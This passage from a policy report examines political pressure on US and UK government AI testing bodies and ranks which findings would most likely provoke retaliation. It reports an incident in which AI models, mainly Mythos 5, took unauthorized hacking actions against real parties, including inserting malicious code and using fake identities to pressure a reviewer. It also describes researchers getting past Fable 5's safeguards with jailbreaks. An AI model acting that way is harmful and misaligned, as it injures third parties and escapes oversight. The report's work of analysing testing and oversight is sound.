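| US intelligence officials, 2025 | Dismissals | Venezuela and Iran assessments | — | — | No effective job protection | — | Officials replaced |
| EPA research office, 2025 | Dissolution | — | — | Staff union | No law required it | Smaller new office | Closed |
| EPA toxicity program, 2025 | Reorganization | Toxicity findings | Chemical industry | Staff union | No law required it | Program offices | Essentially ended |
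| Farm economics service, 2019 | Relocation | Possibly tax findings | — | — | Appropriation | — | Most staff replaced |
| US climate assessment, 2025 | Dismissal of authors | Expected findings | — | Scientists | 1990 statute | Unofficial report | Restarted under a critic |
| Canadian federal scientists, 2007 | Control of interviews | Mostly general | — | Union, open-government campaigners | Government policy | Journal articles | Eased after 2015 election |
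| Experimental Lakes Area, 2012 | End of funding | — | — | Scientists, Ontario | — | — | New operator |
| Canada's Round Table, 2012 | Abolition in budget bill | Advice on carbon pricing | — | — | Statute | — | Closed |
| Canada's polar laboratory, 2012 | End of funding | — | — | — | — | — | Reopened with less money |
| Brazil's space institute, 2019 | Dismissal | Deforestation data | — | — | — | — | Survey continued |
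| UK drug advisers, 2009 | Dismissal | Comparison of drug harms | — | Fellow advisers | Minister's appointment | Independent committee | Council continued |

### What separates survivors from casualties

The clearest difference is whether the attackers needed someone else's consent. In 14 of the 23 cases, a government could act alone or through a parliament it controlled, and it went ahead in all 14. The other nine depended on votes in Congress, where the attacks on GAO, the Chemical Safety Board and the NIH grants failed and the attack on AHCPR only partly succeeded. These cases probably exaggerate the difference, because failed bills leave a record but plans that an administration quietly abandons seldom become public.

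When Congress did have to agree, a body was more likely to survive if the majority respected its defenders. Industry support helped protect the Chemical Safety Board, and insurers and medical societies helped protect AHCPR. OTA's work mainly served legislators, and few people outside Congress would have noticed its absence right away. The CDC's gun researchers had sympathetic legislators but no lobby comparable to the National Rifle Association. GAO is a partial exception, since senators seem to have defended it mainly because they use its work and its rulings protect Congress's control over spending.

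Defenders help a body much less when the executive can act alone. AHRQ still had defenders in 2026, when Carroll spoke to House appropriators for a group representing more than 3,000 researchers and health care professionals (*Testimony of Dr. Aaron Carroll*, 2026). Three months later, the agency halted the grants. A defender with its own money can do more, as Ontario did when it helped rescue the lakes station.

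A statute alone gives weak protection. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) has a statute but no budget, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a statute and a budget but hardly any staff. The law requiring a national climate assessment did not protect the assessment's authors. However, a statute does make a body easier to revive and gives auditors and courts a standard to enforce.

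A body's survival seems to depend more on whether the government needs its output for other purposes, as it needs the labor bureau's price indexes, than on whether a substitute supposedly exists. Opponents accused AHCPR, OTA and the Chemical Safety Board of duplicating other work, but only OTA closed.

A body can also improve its chances of survival by giving up the disputed work, as AHCPR did with its guidelines. The agency's budget had recovered to about $205 million by fiscal 2000, but doctors had lost a source of advice independent of the specialists who performed the operations.

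### Why these patterns are uncertain

With only 23 cases and several overlapping factors, nobody can reliably estimate how much each factor matters. The cases are also not independent, since 17 are American and 8 of those began in 2025 under one administration that was shrinking most of the government. A different president might have used the same powers less often, which would have made legal protections look stronger.

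Famous cases are also overrepresented. Journalists and historians write about an attack when somebody protests, so bodies with organized defenders are more likely to become known. A small office that closed without complaint would not be in the table. If many offices closed this way, defenders matter even more than they appear to in these cases.

The largest gap concerns bodies that avoided attack by staying silent. An agency that shelves an unwelcome study gives politicians nothing to punish, and its budget may look healthy. AHCPR would have looked like this after 1996. The Incidental Economist's *Why a lot of important research is not being done* says that the failed attempt to defund AHCPR left researchers "skittish" about back pain. A list of attacks therefore cannot show how often fear stops a finding from being published, or whether surviving bodies lasted because they learned what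 not to publish.

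## What has happened to government AI testing bodies so far

The main US body that tests advanced AI models has few of the protections that helped other agencies survive. No law establishes it, and the administration can replace its director or change its name without asking Congress. Since the start of 2025 it has lost three directors, changed its name twice and largely stopped publishing. No publicly known finding provoked any of this. The act that looks most like retaliation is a reported order in June 2026 to stop publishing test results. Security concerns could plausibly explain the order, but they do not justify its full scope.

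### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute under an executive order of October 30, 2023, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. That December, House Science Committee leaders from both parties wrote to NIST urging it to be careful with the institute's research funding, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023).

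The institute's staff test whether a model can help someone do things such as break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They cannot force companies to cooperate, so they rely on voluntary agreements. They reached the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. According to NIST, the institute and its British counterpart have jointly tested some models before their public release.

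President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order soon after returning to office, but the institute stayed open. The first serious threat came in February 2025, when news outlets reported that NIST was about to dismiss up to 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the plan covered employees still on probation, which usually lasts a year. Most of the institute's staff were on probation, so a 15% cut to NIST could have left the institute with almost no one. However, the administration was targeting probationary employees throughout the government, so the fact that the institute was new explains the threat better than its findings do.

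The institute survived, and it had supporters in Congress. The Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, publicly requested that the institute expand its work on Chinese AI.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the core mission would continue. MacKenzie was mostly right, since the center kept testing models for dangerous abilities. Lutnick objected to Biden's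 approach to AI and cited no test result, so the change was a choice about priorities.

### Public tests of Chinese models

CAISI's best-known public reports have been about Chinese models. On September 30, 2025, it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. NIST (2025) reported that when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that November. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but found that it trailed the leading American ones.

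CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, illustrates what a government tester can add to a company's own claims. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public, which are harder for a company to prepare a model for.

It then combined the results with a method from educational testing, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

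**Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put V4 about eight months behind the best American models because it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. The evaluation placed models on one scale by fitting a formula to many models' results. In this formula, a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus had about three times the odds of solving a given task.

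These findings suited an administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so their publication is weak evidence that the center could publish an unwelcome result.

### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he was out of the job within four days. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions.

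The White House forced Burns out after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account summarized by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The department gave a vaguer explanation to Mitchell (2026) for *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, saying it had decided to move in a different direction. The department appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

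Both accounts could be true, since officials could have changed direction because of Burns's former employer. Burns had no time to publish anything as director, so his removal cannot have been punishment for a finding made under his leadership. The removal may still make the center harder to staff, since many of the people who best understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them.

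Soon after Fall took over, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In May the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported, but the testing continued.

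### The order to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that made part of the government's AI testing secret. In it, he directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying, and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Trump also called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release.

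A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the instruction to fears that people could use new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government. Some officials thought the order had given CAISI's work to a new group.

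The security concern is serious because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack, and even a ranking could show criminals or spies which model is most worth stealing. Summary scores are much less risky, and CAISI resumed publishing some within six weeks.

On July 17 the center released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On July 23 it and the British institute published a joint test of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. In one exercise, the models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The center told the public roughly how good the leading American models were at hacking six weeks after officials had reportedly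 stopped its reports over such dangers. Officials may have made an exception for reports about Chinese models or relaxed the order for a time. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

Members of both parties objected. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He agreed that the NSA's expertise was valuable and that the government had to protect important systems, but argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's results and that its DeepSeek reports helped businesses avoid unsafe models. Budd's proposal is better than a general halt because officials could withhold dangerous details and still release the main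 results.

In August, Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick asking him to explain the changes of director, the removed web page and the blocked reports (Khanna, 2026). He also complained that CAISI no longer published tests of Chinese models for propaganda, although Trump's own AI plan required it to. The June order cannot fully explain that omission, because CAISI's May report on DeepSeek V4 had already left out such a test.

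The administration has also been secretive about the rules of its testing arrangement. Despite an agreement in September, the White House cyber office declined to release key documents about the arrangement to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Security is usually a weaker reason to hide how a program works than to hide a method of attack.

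### Was the halt retaliation?

The halt came one week after the executive order, and this timing points to the order more than to any report. CAISI had published its last known model evaluation more than five weeks before the halt, and it was good news for American companies. The instruction also covered model reports in general, not a single report or line of research.

The Pentagon also ended public reports from its weapons-testing office in 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That suggests the administration favors secrecy more broadly. The change is concerning because Congress gave that office responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986 after Army officials had allegedly misled legislators about an armored vehicle.

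There is also no sign that the tested companies asked for the halt. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington in June and told Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring approval for new models, The Next Web reported. OpenAI has an interest in that position, since voluntary testing would restrict it less than licensing. But it was asking for more government research, while the National Rifle Association in the 1990s wanted less.

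The publication of the GLM-5.2 assessment is further evidence against retaliation, because its findings were not entirely welcome. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of an American model from December 2025 and hacking abilities that matched those of one from February. This implies a gap of about six months overall and four months in hacking, compared with the eight months CAISI had reported for DeepSeek V4. The measurements are too rough to prove that China was catching up, but a government determined to hide bad news would have had some reason to withhold the report.

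Fall resigned on July 20, three days after that assessment came out. The timing would look suspicious if he had been dismissed, and Khanna's letter, citing press reports, said the White House had ousted him. But the Commerce Department confirmed a resignation. A department official told Axios, in *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, that the appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Fall's early exit is still odd, because the department had introduced him as the center's next director without calling the job temporary. His departure did not immediately stop the center from publishing results, since it released those for Kimi K3 three days after he resigned.

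Officials would likely have imposed the halt whatever CAISI's latest report had concluded, so it was probably not retaliation. No known finding triggered the layoff threat, the name changes, the departures of Burns and Fall, or the closer White House supervision that followed. Nobody in the administration has publicly blamed a CAISI result for any of these events, whereas President Trump openly blamed the jobs figures when he dismissed the labor statistics chief.

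The evidence for this conclusion is incomplete, because CAISI tests American models under private agreements and an unwelcome result could have angered somebody without the public hearing of it. Officials also have less need to punish a testing body if they can ignore its findings. In June the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before. Transformer reported that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders.

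### A small budget and a larger request

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for NIST's work on AI. In April 2026, more than two dozen companies, universities and advocacy groups cited those figures in a letter asking U.S. House appropriators for an increase. The center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its funding this year to about $15 million.

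For fiscal 2027, the White House asked Congress to raise the center's budget to $27 million. It also asked to cut NIST as a whole by 54%, from $1.85 billion to $854 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-time projects that Congress had added. Excluding those projects, NIST's budget would still fall by about 28%, so the administration was treating the center much better than its parent agency.

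The budget request, published in April, included $5 million for research on advanced models and for publishing evaluations of them. Two months later, officials told the center to stop publishing. The newest models' hacking abilities may have alarmed officials enough to change their minds, or the officials who wrote the budget may have disagreed with those who ordered the halt. Either explanation fits these events better than a long-standing plan to silence the center.

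| Measure | Amount for the center | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million | Law |
| Federal technology fund | $10 million over two years | Loan |
| Fiscal 2027 White House request | $27 million | Final appropriation pending |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Before a House committee in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Unintroduced draft in mid-2026 |

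The two bills would authorize the money but not appropriate it. The House Science Committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 25 with nine other AI bills, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026). Some members wanted more money, but House rules kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million limit that the Appropriations Committee set.

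Writing the center and its duties into law may be the bill's more useful provision. Statutes have protected other bodies only weakly, but a statute would at least make the center harder to abolish quietly. The bill also calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST. The larger draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have moved the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department and let it license private auditors of AI models. The draft stalled because most Democrats opposed its limits on state AI laws.

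### Closer to the White House

The center changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and NIST was using it on its *Super intelligence* page by September 30.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current duties, which include leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking and making chemical weapons. The list does not mention publishing the results. The center is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This duty could conflict with the evaluations, because a report that an American model is dangerous would help a foreign government argue for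 regulating it.

On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still had no permanent director more than three months after Fall resigned, and Raman was running it alongside NIST.

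Supporters of the arrangement argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The argument about attention is fairly strong, because the center had little say in the decision to block Anthropic's models, and its results might have more influence if they reached the president's advisers directly. The argument about money is weaker, because the White House had already requested $27 million before these moves and Congress will decide how much the center gets.

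Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered one, but the fear is reasonable because Cairncross reportedly helped order the halt in publication and would now supervise some of the people who write the reports. The EPA's new science office, which is also close to political appointees, has already drawn similar complaints. Former officials described the center's new arrangement anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, which suggests that at least some people there are already cautious.

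### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute is much larger than CAISSI, the American center, and has more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press put CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Transformer estimated the British budget at almost six times the American center's $15 million, which gives a similar figure.

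The legal position of Britain's AI Security Institute is not obviously stronger. Ministers created it in 2023 within a government department, without an act of Parliament, and it has no direct power to regulate companies. Its influence comes from expertise and connections. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spy agency, became its interim director.

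These ties resemble the ones that worry critics in Washington, but they have not stopped the institute's findings from reaching the public. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, describe several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. Companies write these documents, so they are less independent than a government report, but they show that testers with close links to intelligence agencies can disclose some weaknesses in leading models. The institute also put its name to the Kimi K3 results.

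The clearest sign of political influence came in February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would no longer work on social issues such as bias and disinformation. It made the change days after a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation of AI. The timing may reflect American pressure, a shift in Britain's own priorities, or both. No known finding about bias or disinformation prompted the change, so it looks like a decision about what to study rather than retaliation.

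British ministers have not publicly attacked the institute's results or, as far as is known, blocked a report. One reason may be that most of the leading models it tests come from American companies, so a bad result seldom embarrasses the British government, which pays for the tests. If ministers wanted to weaken the institute, they could probably do it through their department's budget, without a public fight like those between Congress and the White House.

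## Which AI test findings are most likely to provoke retaliation

An AI testing body is most likely to face retaliation for showing that official safeguards or voluntary pledges do not work, because that would embarrass the officials who control the body. It is least likely to face retaliation for reporting that a Chinese model is weak. No government AI tester is publicly known to have been punished for a particular finding, so the ranking below is a forecast. It applies mainly to CAISI, the US center, and assumes that the center has published the finding or is about to.

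| Rank | Finding | Who loses | Likely defenders | Control over the tester | Most likely lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Official safeguards or company pledges fail | Officials who promised them; companies | Outside researchers, legislators who want binding rules | Those officials supervise it | Blocking publication |
| 2 | A system the government uses fails | The agency and its supplier | Auditors, oversight committees | The agency controls access to the system | Classifying the result |
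| 3 | An American model is politically biased | Its developer, sometimes the party in power | The opposing party | Officials set its duties | Ending the tests |
| 4 | An American model is too dangerous to release | Its developer and investors | Security officials | The developer supplies the model | Withdrawing access |
| 5 | A foreign model is weak or unsafe | Its developer | The administration, American companies | None | None |

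### Foreign models

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick welcomed the center's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, saying it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025). DeepSeek could do little in response. It has no influence over the center's budget, and the center did not need its cooperation because anyone can download its open-weight models.

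A report that Chinese models are catching up would be less welcome. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The US center's assessment of GLM-5.2 reached a similar conclusion, and officials allowed its publication. Such results also help people seeking more money for American AI, so they have supporters as well as opponents.

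### The export controls of June 2026

When someone finds a serious weakness in an American model, officials may act against the developer instead of the tester. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards against its use for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Amazon researchers then got Fable to identify software flaws despite the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026).

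On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Lawfare described the ban as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Officials blamed Anthropic for the export controls. One complained to Fox Business of the company's "recklessness" (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that officials had first called without giving details and asked it to withdraw Fable within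 90 minutes.

Anthropic had a fairly strong technical defense. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names several less capable models that could find the same flaws, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

This episode is why a finding that an American model is dangerous ranks only fourth. Officials used the bad news to take more control over new models and had no reason to punish the people who reported it. But Amazon is a rich private company, so its experience is weak evidence of how officials would treat their own testers. The administration was also already in a dispute with Anthropic and might be less receptive to bad news about a company it favors. However, DW reported that the administration also asked OpenAI to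 limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so its caution extended beyond Anthropic.

A developer cannot dismiss a government tester, but it can end a voluntary testing agreement. After the controls, Anthropic instead promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside evaluators and computing power for their tests. A company that needs official goodwill to sell its product has good reason to cooperate. But the computing power could become a problem later, because testers who rely on it have more to lose by offending the company.

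### Britain's hacking report and the loss of access

In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published a finding that was awkward for two American developers and for the institute itself. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which testers gave models internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused.

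The institute admitted that it had not properly monitored the exercise as it ran, and that faulty instructions had made some tasks look impossible to solve legitimately. Anyone who wanted to restrict the institute could have cited those mistakes instead of the findings, but there is no public sign that a minister or company did. GitHub, which hosted the software project, helped clean up. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another incident the same day. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' models.

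The next month the institute lost early access to new American models. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it, and on September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The two companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

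The request was probably not retaliation, although its timing looks suspicious. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that the White House was already deciding who could use new models in mid-July, before the hacking incident. The White House also dropped the request after 17 days, although the institute had not retracted anything. The official's claim that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" is more doubtful, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the British institute among those that tested Fable's safeguards before its release, though US agencies may have gone first.

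Whatever the motive, the White House interrupted the British institute's work just by making a request to two companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. A future administration that did want to punish a finding could disrupt the institute's access in the same way.

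### Political bias

Bias findings rank third because the reaction depends on the direction of the bias. Officials welcomed the finding that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. They would probably also welcome a report that an American model was unfair to the president, and might use it against the developer. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a future government could make companies "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X" before approving a release.

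The center would be at greater risk of retaliation if it found that a model from a favored company leaned toward the president, or that a model the president had called biased was fair. The center would also be harder to defend than in a dispute over hacking, because testers can check whether a model broke into a network, but people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer on abortion or immigration. An official could cite that disagreement as a respectable scientific reason to end the tests.

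Neither government has faced such a finding lately. Britain dropped bias from its institute's work in 2025, and the US center left propaganda out of its 2026 report on DeepSeek V4. Testers who do not look for bias are unlikely to report any, so the third place in the ranking may never matter in practice.

### Government systems and official promises

A report that the government's own AI system had failed would embarrass both the supplier and the agency that bought the system. The agency would still want to know about the fault, especially if lives depended on the system. Its leaders could avoid the embarrassment by classifying the result, and would then have little reason to punish anyone. The risk to testers would rise if the result leaked or Congress demanded it. No public case involves an AI tester, so this finding's second-place ranking is based on older disputes, such as the one over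 the Army's armored vehicle.

Findings about official promises are more likely to provoke retaliation because the testers are so close to the officials they embarrass. The administration relies on a voluntary arrangement for checking new models, although the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it "voluntary" in name only. If the government's testing center found that a model released under that arrangement still gave useful help to hackers, the finding would discredit the arrangement and the White House officials who run it. Those officials include Sean Cairncross, who reportedly helped order the halt to the testing center's publications.

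The closest real case had a welcome result. Anthropic wrote that the center had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That result helped the company and gave officials a reason to lift the controls. A negative verdict would have forced the Commerce Department either to keep a popular product off the market or to overrule its own testers. Nobody outside the department knows whether it would have made such a verdict public.

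Britain offers some evidence against ranking this kind of finding as the most likely to provoke retaliation. On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, whose government had regulated AI more lightly than the rest of Europe. Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, reported that a breakthrough had accelerated AI development and that the people behind it risked losing control. The warning implied that existing protections might be inadequate, yet Burnham's office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). That is a good sign, though it is too early to know how the government will treat the institute if the warning becomes politically damaging.

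### How AI testers differ from older research bodies

Older government bodies could usually carry on if one company refused to cooperate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, still publishes job figures even though many employers do not answer its survey. But only a few companies make the most advanced AI models, so if one of them refuses, an AI tester loses a large part of what it is supposed to study.

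Without developers' cooperation, a government testing body can still test a model after release, but it cannot give an early warning or study the model with its safeguards off. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers had frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily repeat those tests, whereas foundations and universities could still study gun deaths when the CDC withdrew from gun research.

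Secrecy also makes retaliation harder to prove. To judge whether a suspicious dismissal was retaliation, an outsider needs to know what the body found and when. If the finding is classified, there is no public date to compare with the dismissal and nothing visible for a lobbyist to complain about.

The AI center's small budget also makes retaliation harder to detect. The attempt to halve the Government Accountability Office's budget was public because it required a spending bill. An official could stop a line of testing at the AI center by reassigning a handful of experts, without changing the budget or going to Congress.

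### How testers could avoid trouble

Testers who expect these reactions can protect themselves by choosing safe subjects. They might compare Chinese models with American ones, or measure how well a model can hack but never check whether its developer kept a promise. Each report could be accurate, and only someone who compared the center's reports with its official duties would notice the omission.

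Testers who fear retaliation can also choose a convenient threshold. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which gets a model to do one forbidden thing, from a universal one, which enables a whole class of harmful behavior. At the time of the export controls, testers had found narrow jailbreaks for Fable but no universal one, so whether the model passed depended on which kind counted. Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker can use them and how easy they are to find. These grades would be more informative than a single pass mark, but a tester worried about retaliation could still set each one too low.

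The unit of measurement also affects how likely a finding is to provoke retaliation. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A tester could truthfully report either number, but a company would much prefer the 99%.

The British hacking report shows how hard it is to tell caution from avoidance. The institute's summary gave the rate of misbehavior as ten runs in 122, or 8%. But nine of those ten involved Mythos 5, which took part in only 43 runs, so the rate for that model was 21%. The institute published the numbers needed to calculate this, and had good reason not to stress the higher rate, because most of the incidents came from one connected line of activity. The unusual test conditions also justified its advice to interpret the results "with caution and nuance". An institute afraid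 of retaliation might have used the same words, but it probably would not have named the models or described its own mistakes, as this one did.

Testers also have to consider what others will do with their results. After June 2026, an American tester who reports a minor flaw knows that officials might respond by shutting down a product with hundreds of millions of users. That could lead a conscientious tester to withhold a finding even if no superior has threatened them. In Britain, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. The institute needs the goodwill of companies that its findings may help others to regulate.

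Committing to tests in advance, as the US center did for DeepSeek V4, makes it harder to change a threshold after seeing the results, but it does not stop testers from leaving out an awkward subject at the start. An outside body would have to set part of the program to prevent that.

### Why retaliation may not come

AI developers have their own reasons to want credible tests. A bank is more likely to buy a model that an independent body has examined, and a common standard would make it harder for officials to single out one developer. Anthropic objected to the June order but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes growing agreement among companies, researchers and both political parties that someone other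 than the developer should test models before release. It proposes that a federal clearinghouse assign accredited private testers to developers, which would make it harder for a developer to drop a tester it disliked.

The center has political support on the right as well as the left. The James Madison Institute praised the center's voluntary evaluations, although it fears political tests. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has members from three parties, listed the British institute's lack of legal power to obtain models as a gap to close. Such a power would help with a reluctant company, but less if the White House had told the company not to cooperate.

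This support makes an open attack less likely. It protects less against quiet measures, which need no vote, and companies may value testing in general but resent a bad result of their own. The top ranking would be wrong if the center reported publicly that officially approved safeguards had failed and a year later still had its staff, its access and its freedom to publish. The bottom ranking would be wrong if officials silenced the center for calling a Chinese model weak. Fourth place would be too low if a developer ended its agreement soon after a critical report but kept sharing models with other testers.

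Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. They could hold hearings on blocked reports and pass a standalone bill to write the center into law, but President Trump could veto that bill. They could also use the Commerce Department's annual spending bill to require the center to publish unclassified summaries of its results. Trump would find that harder to block because he would have to veto the department's funding too.
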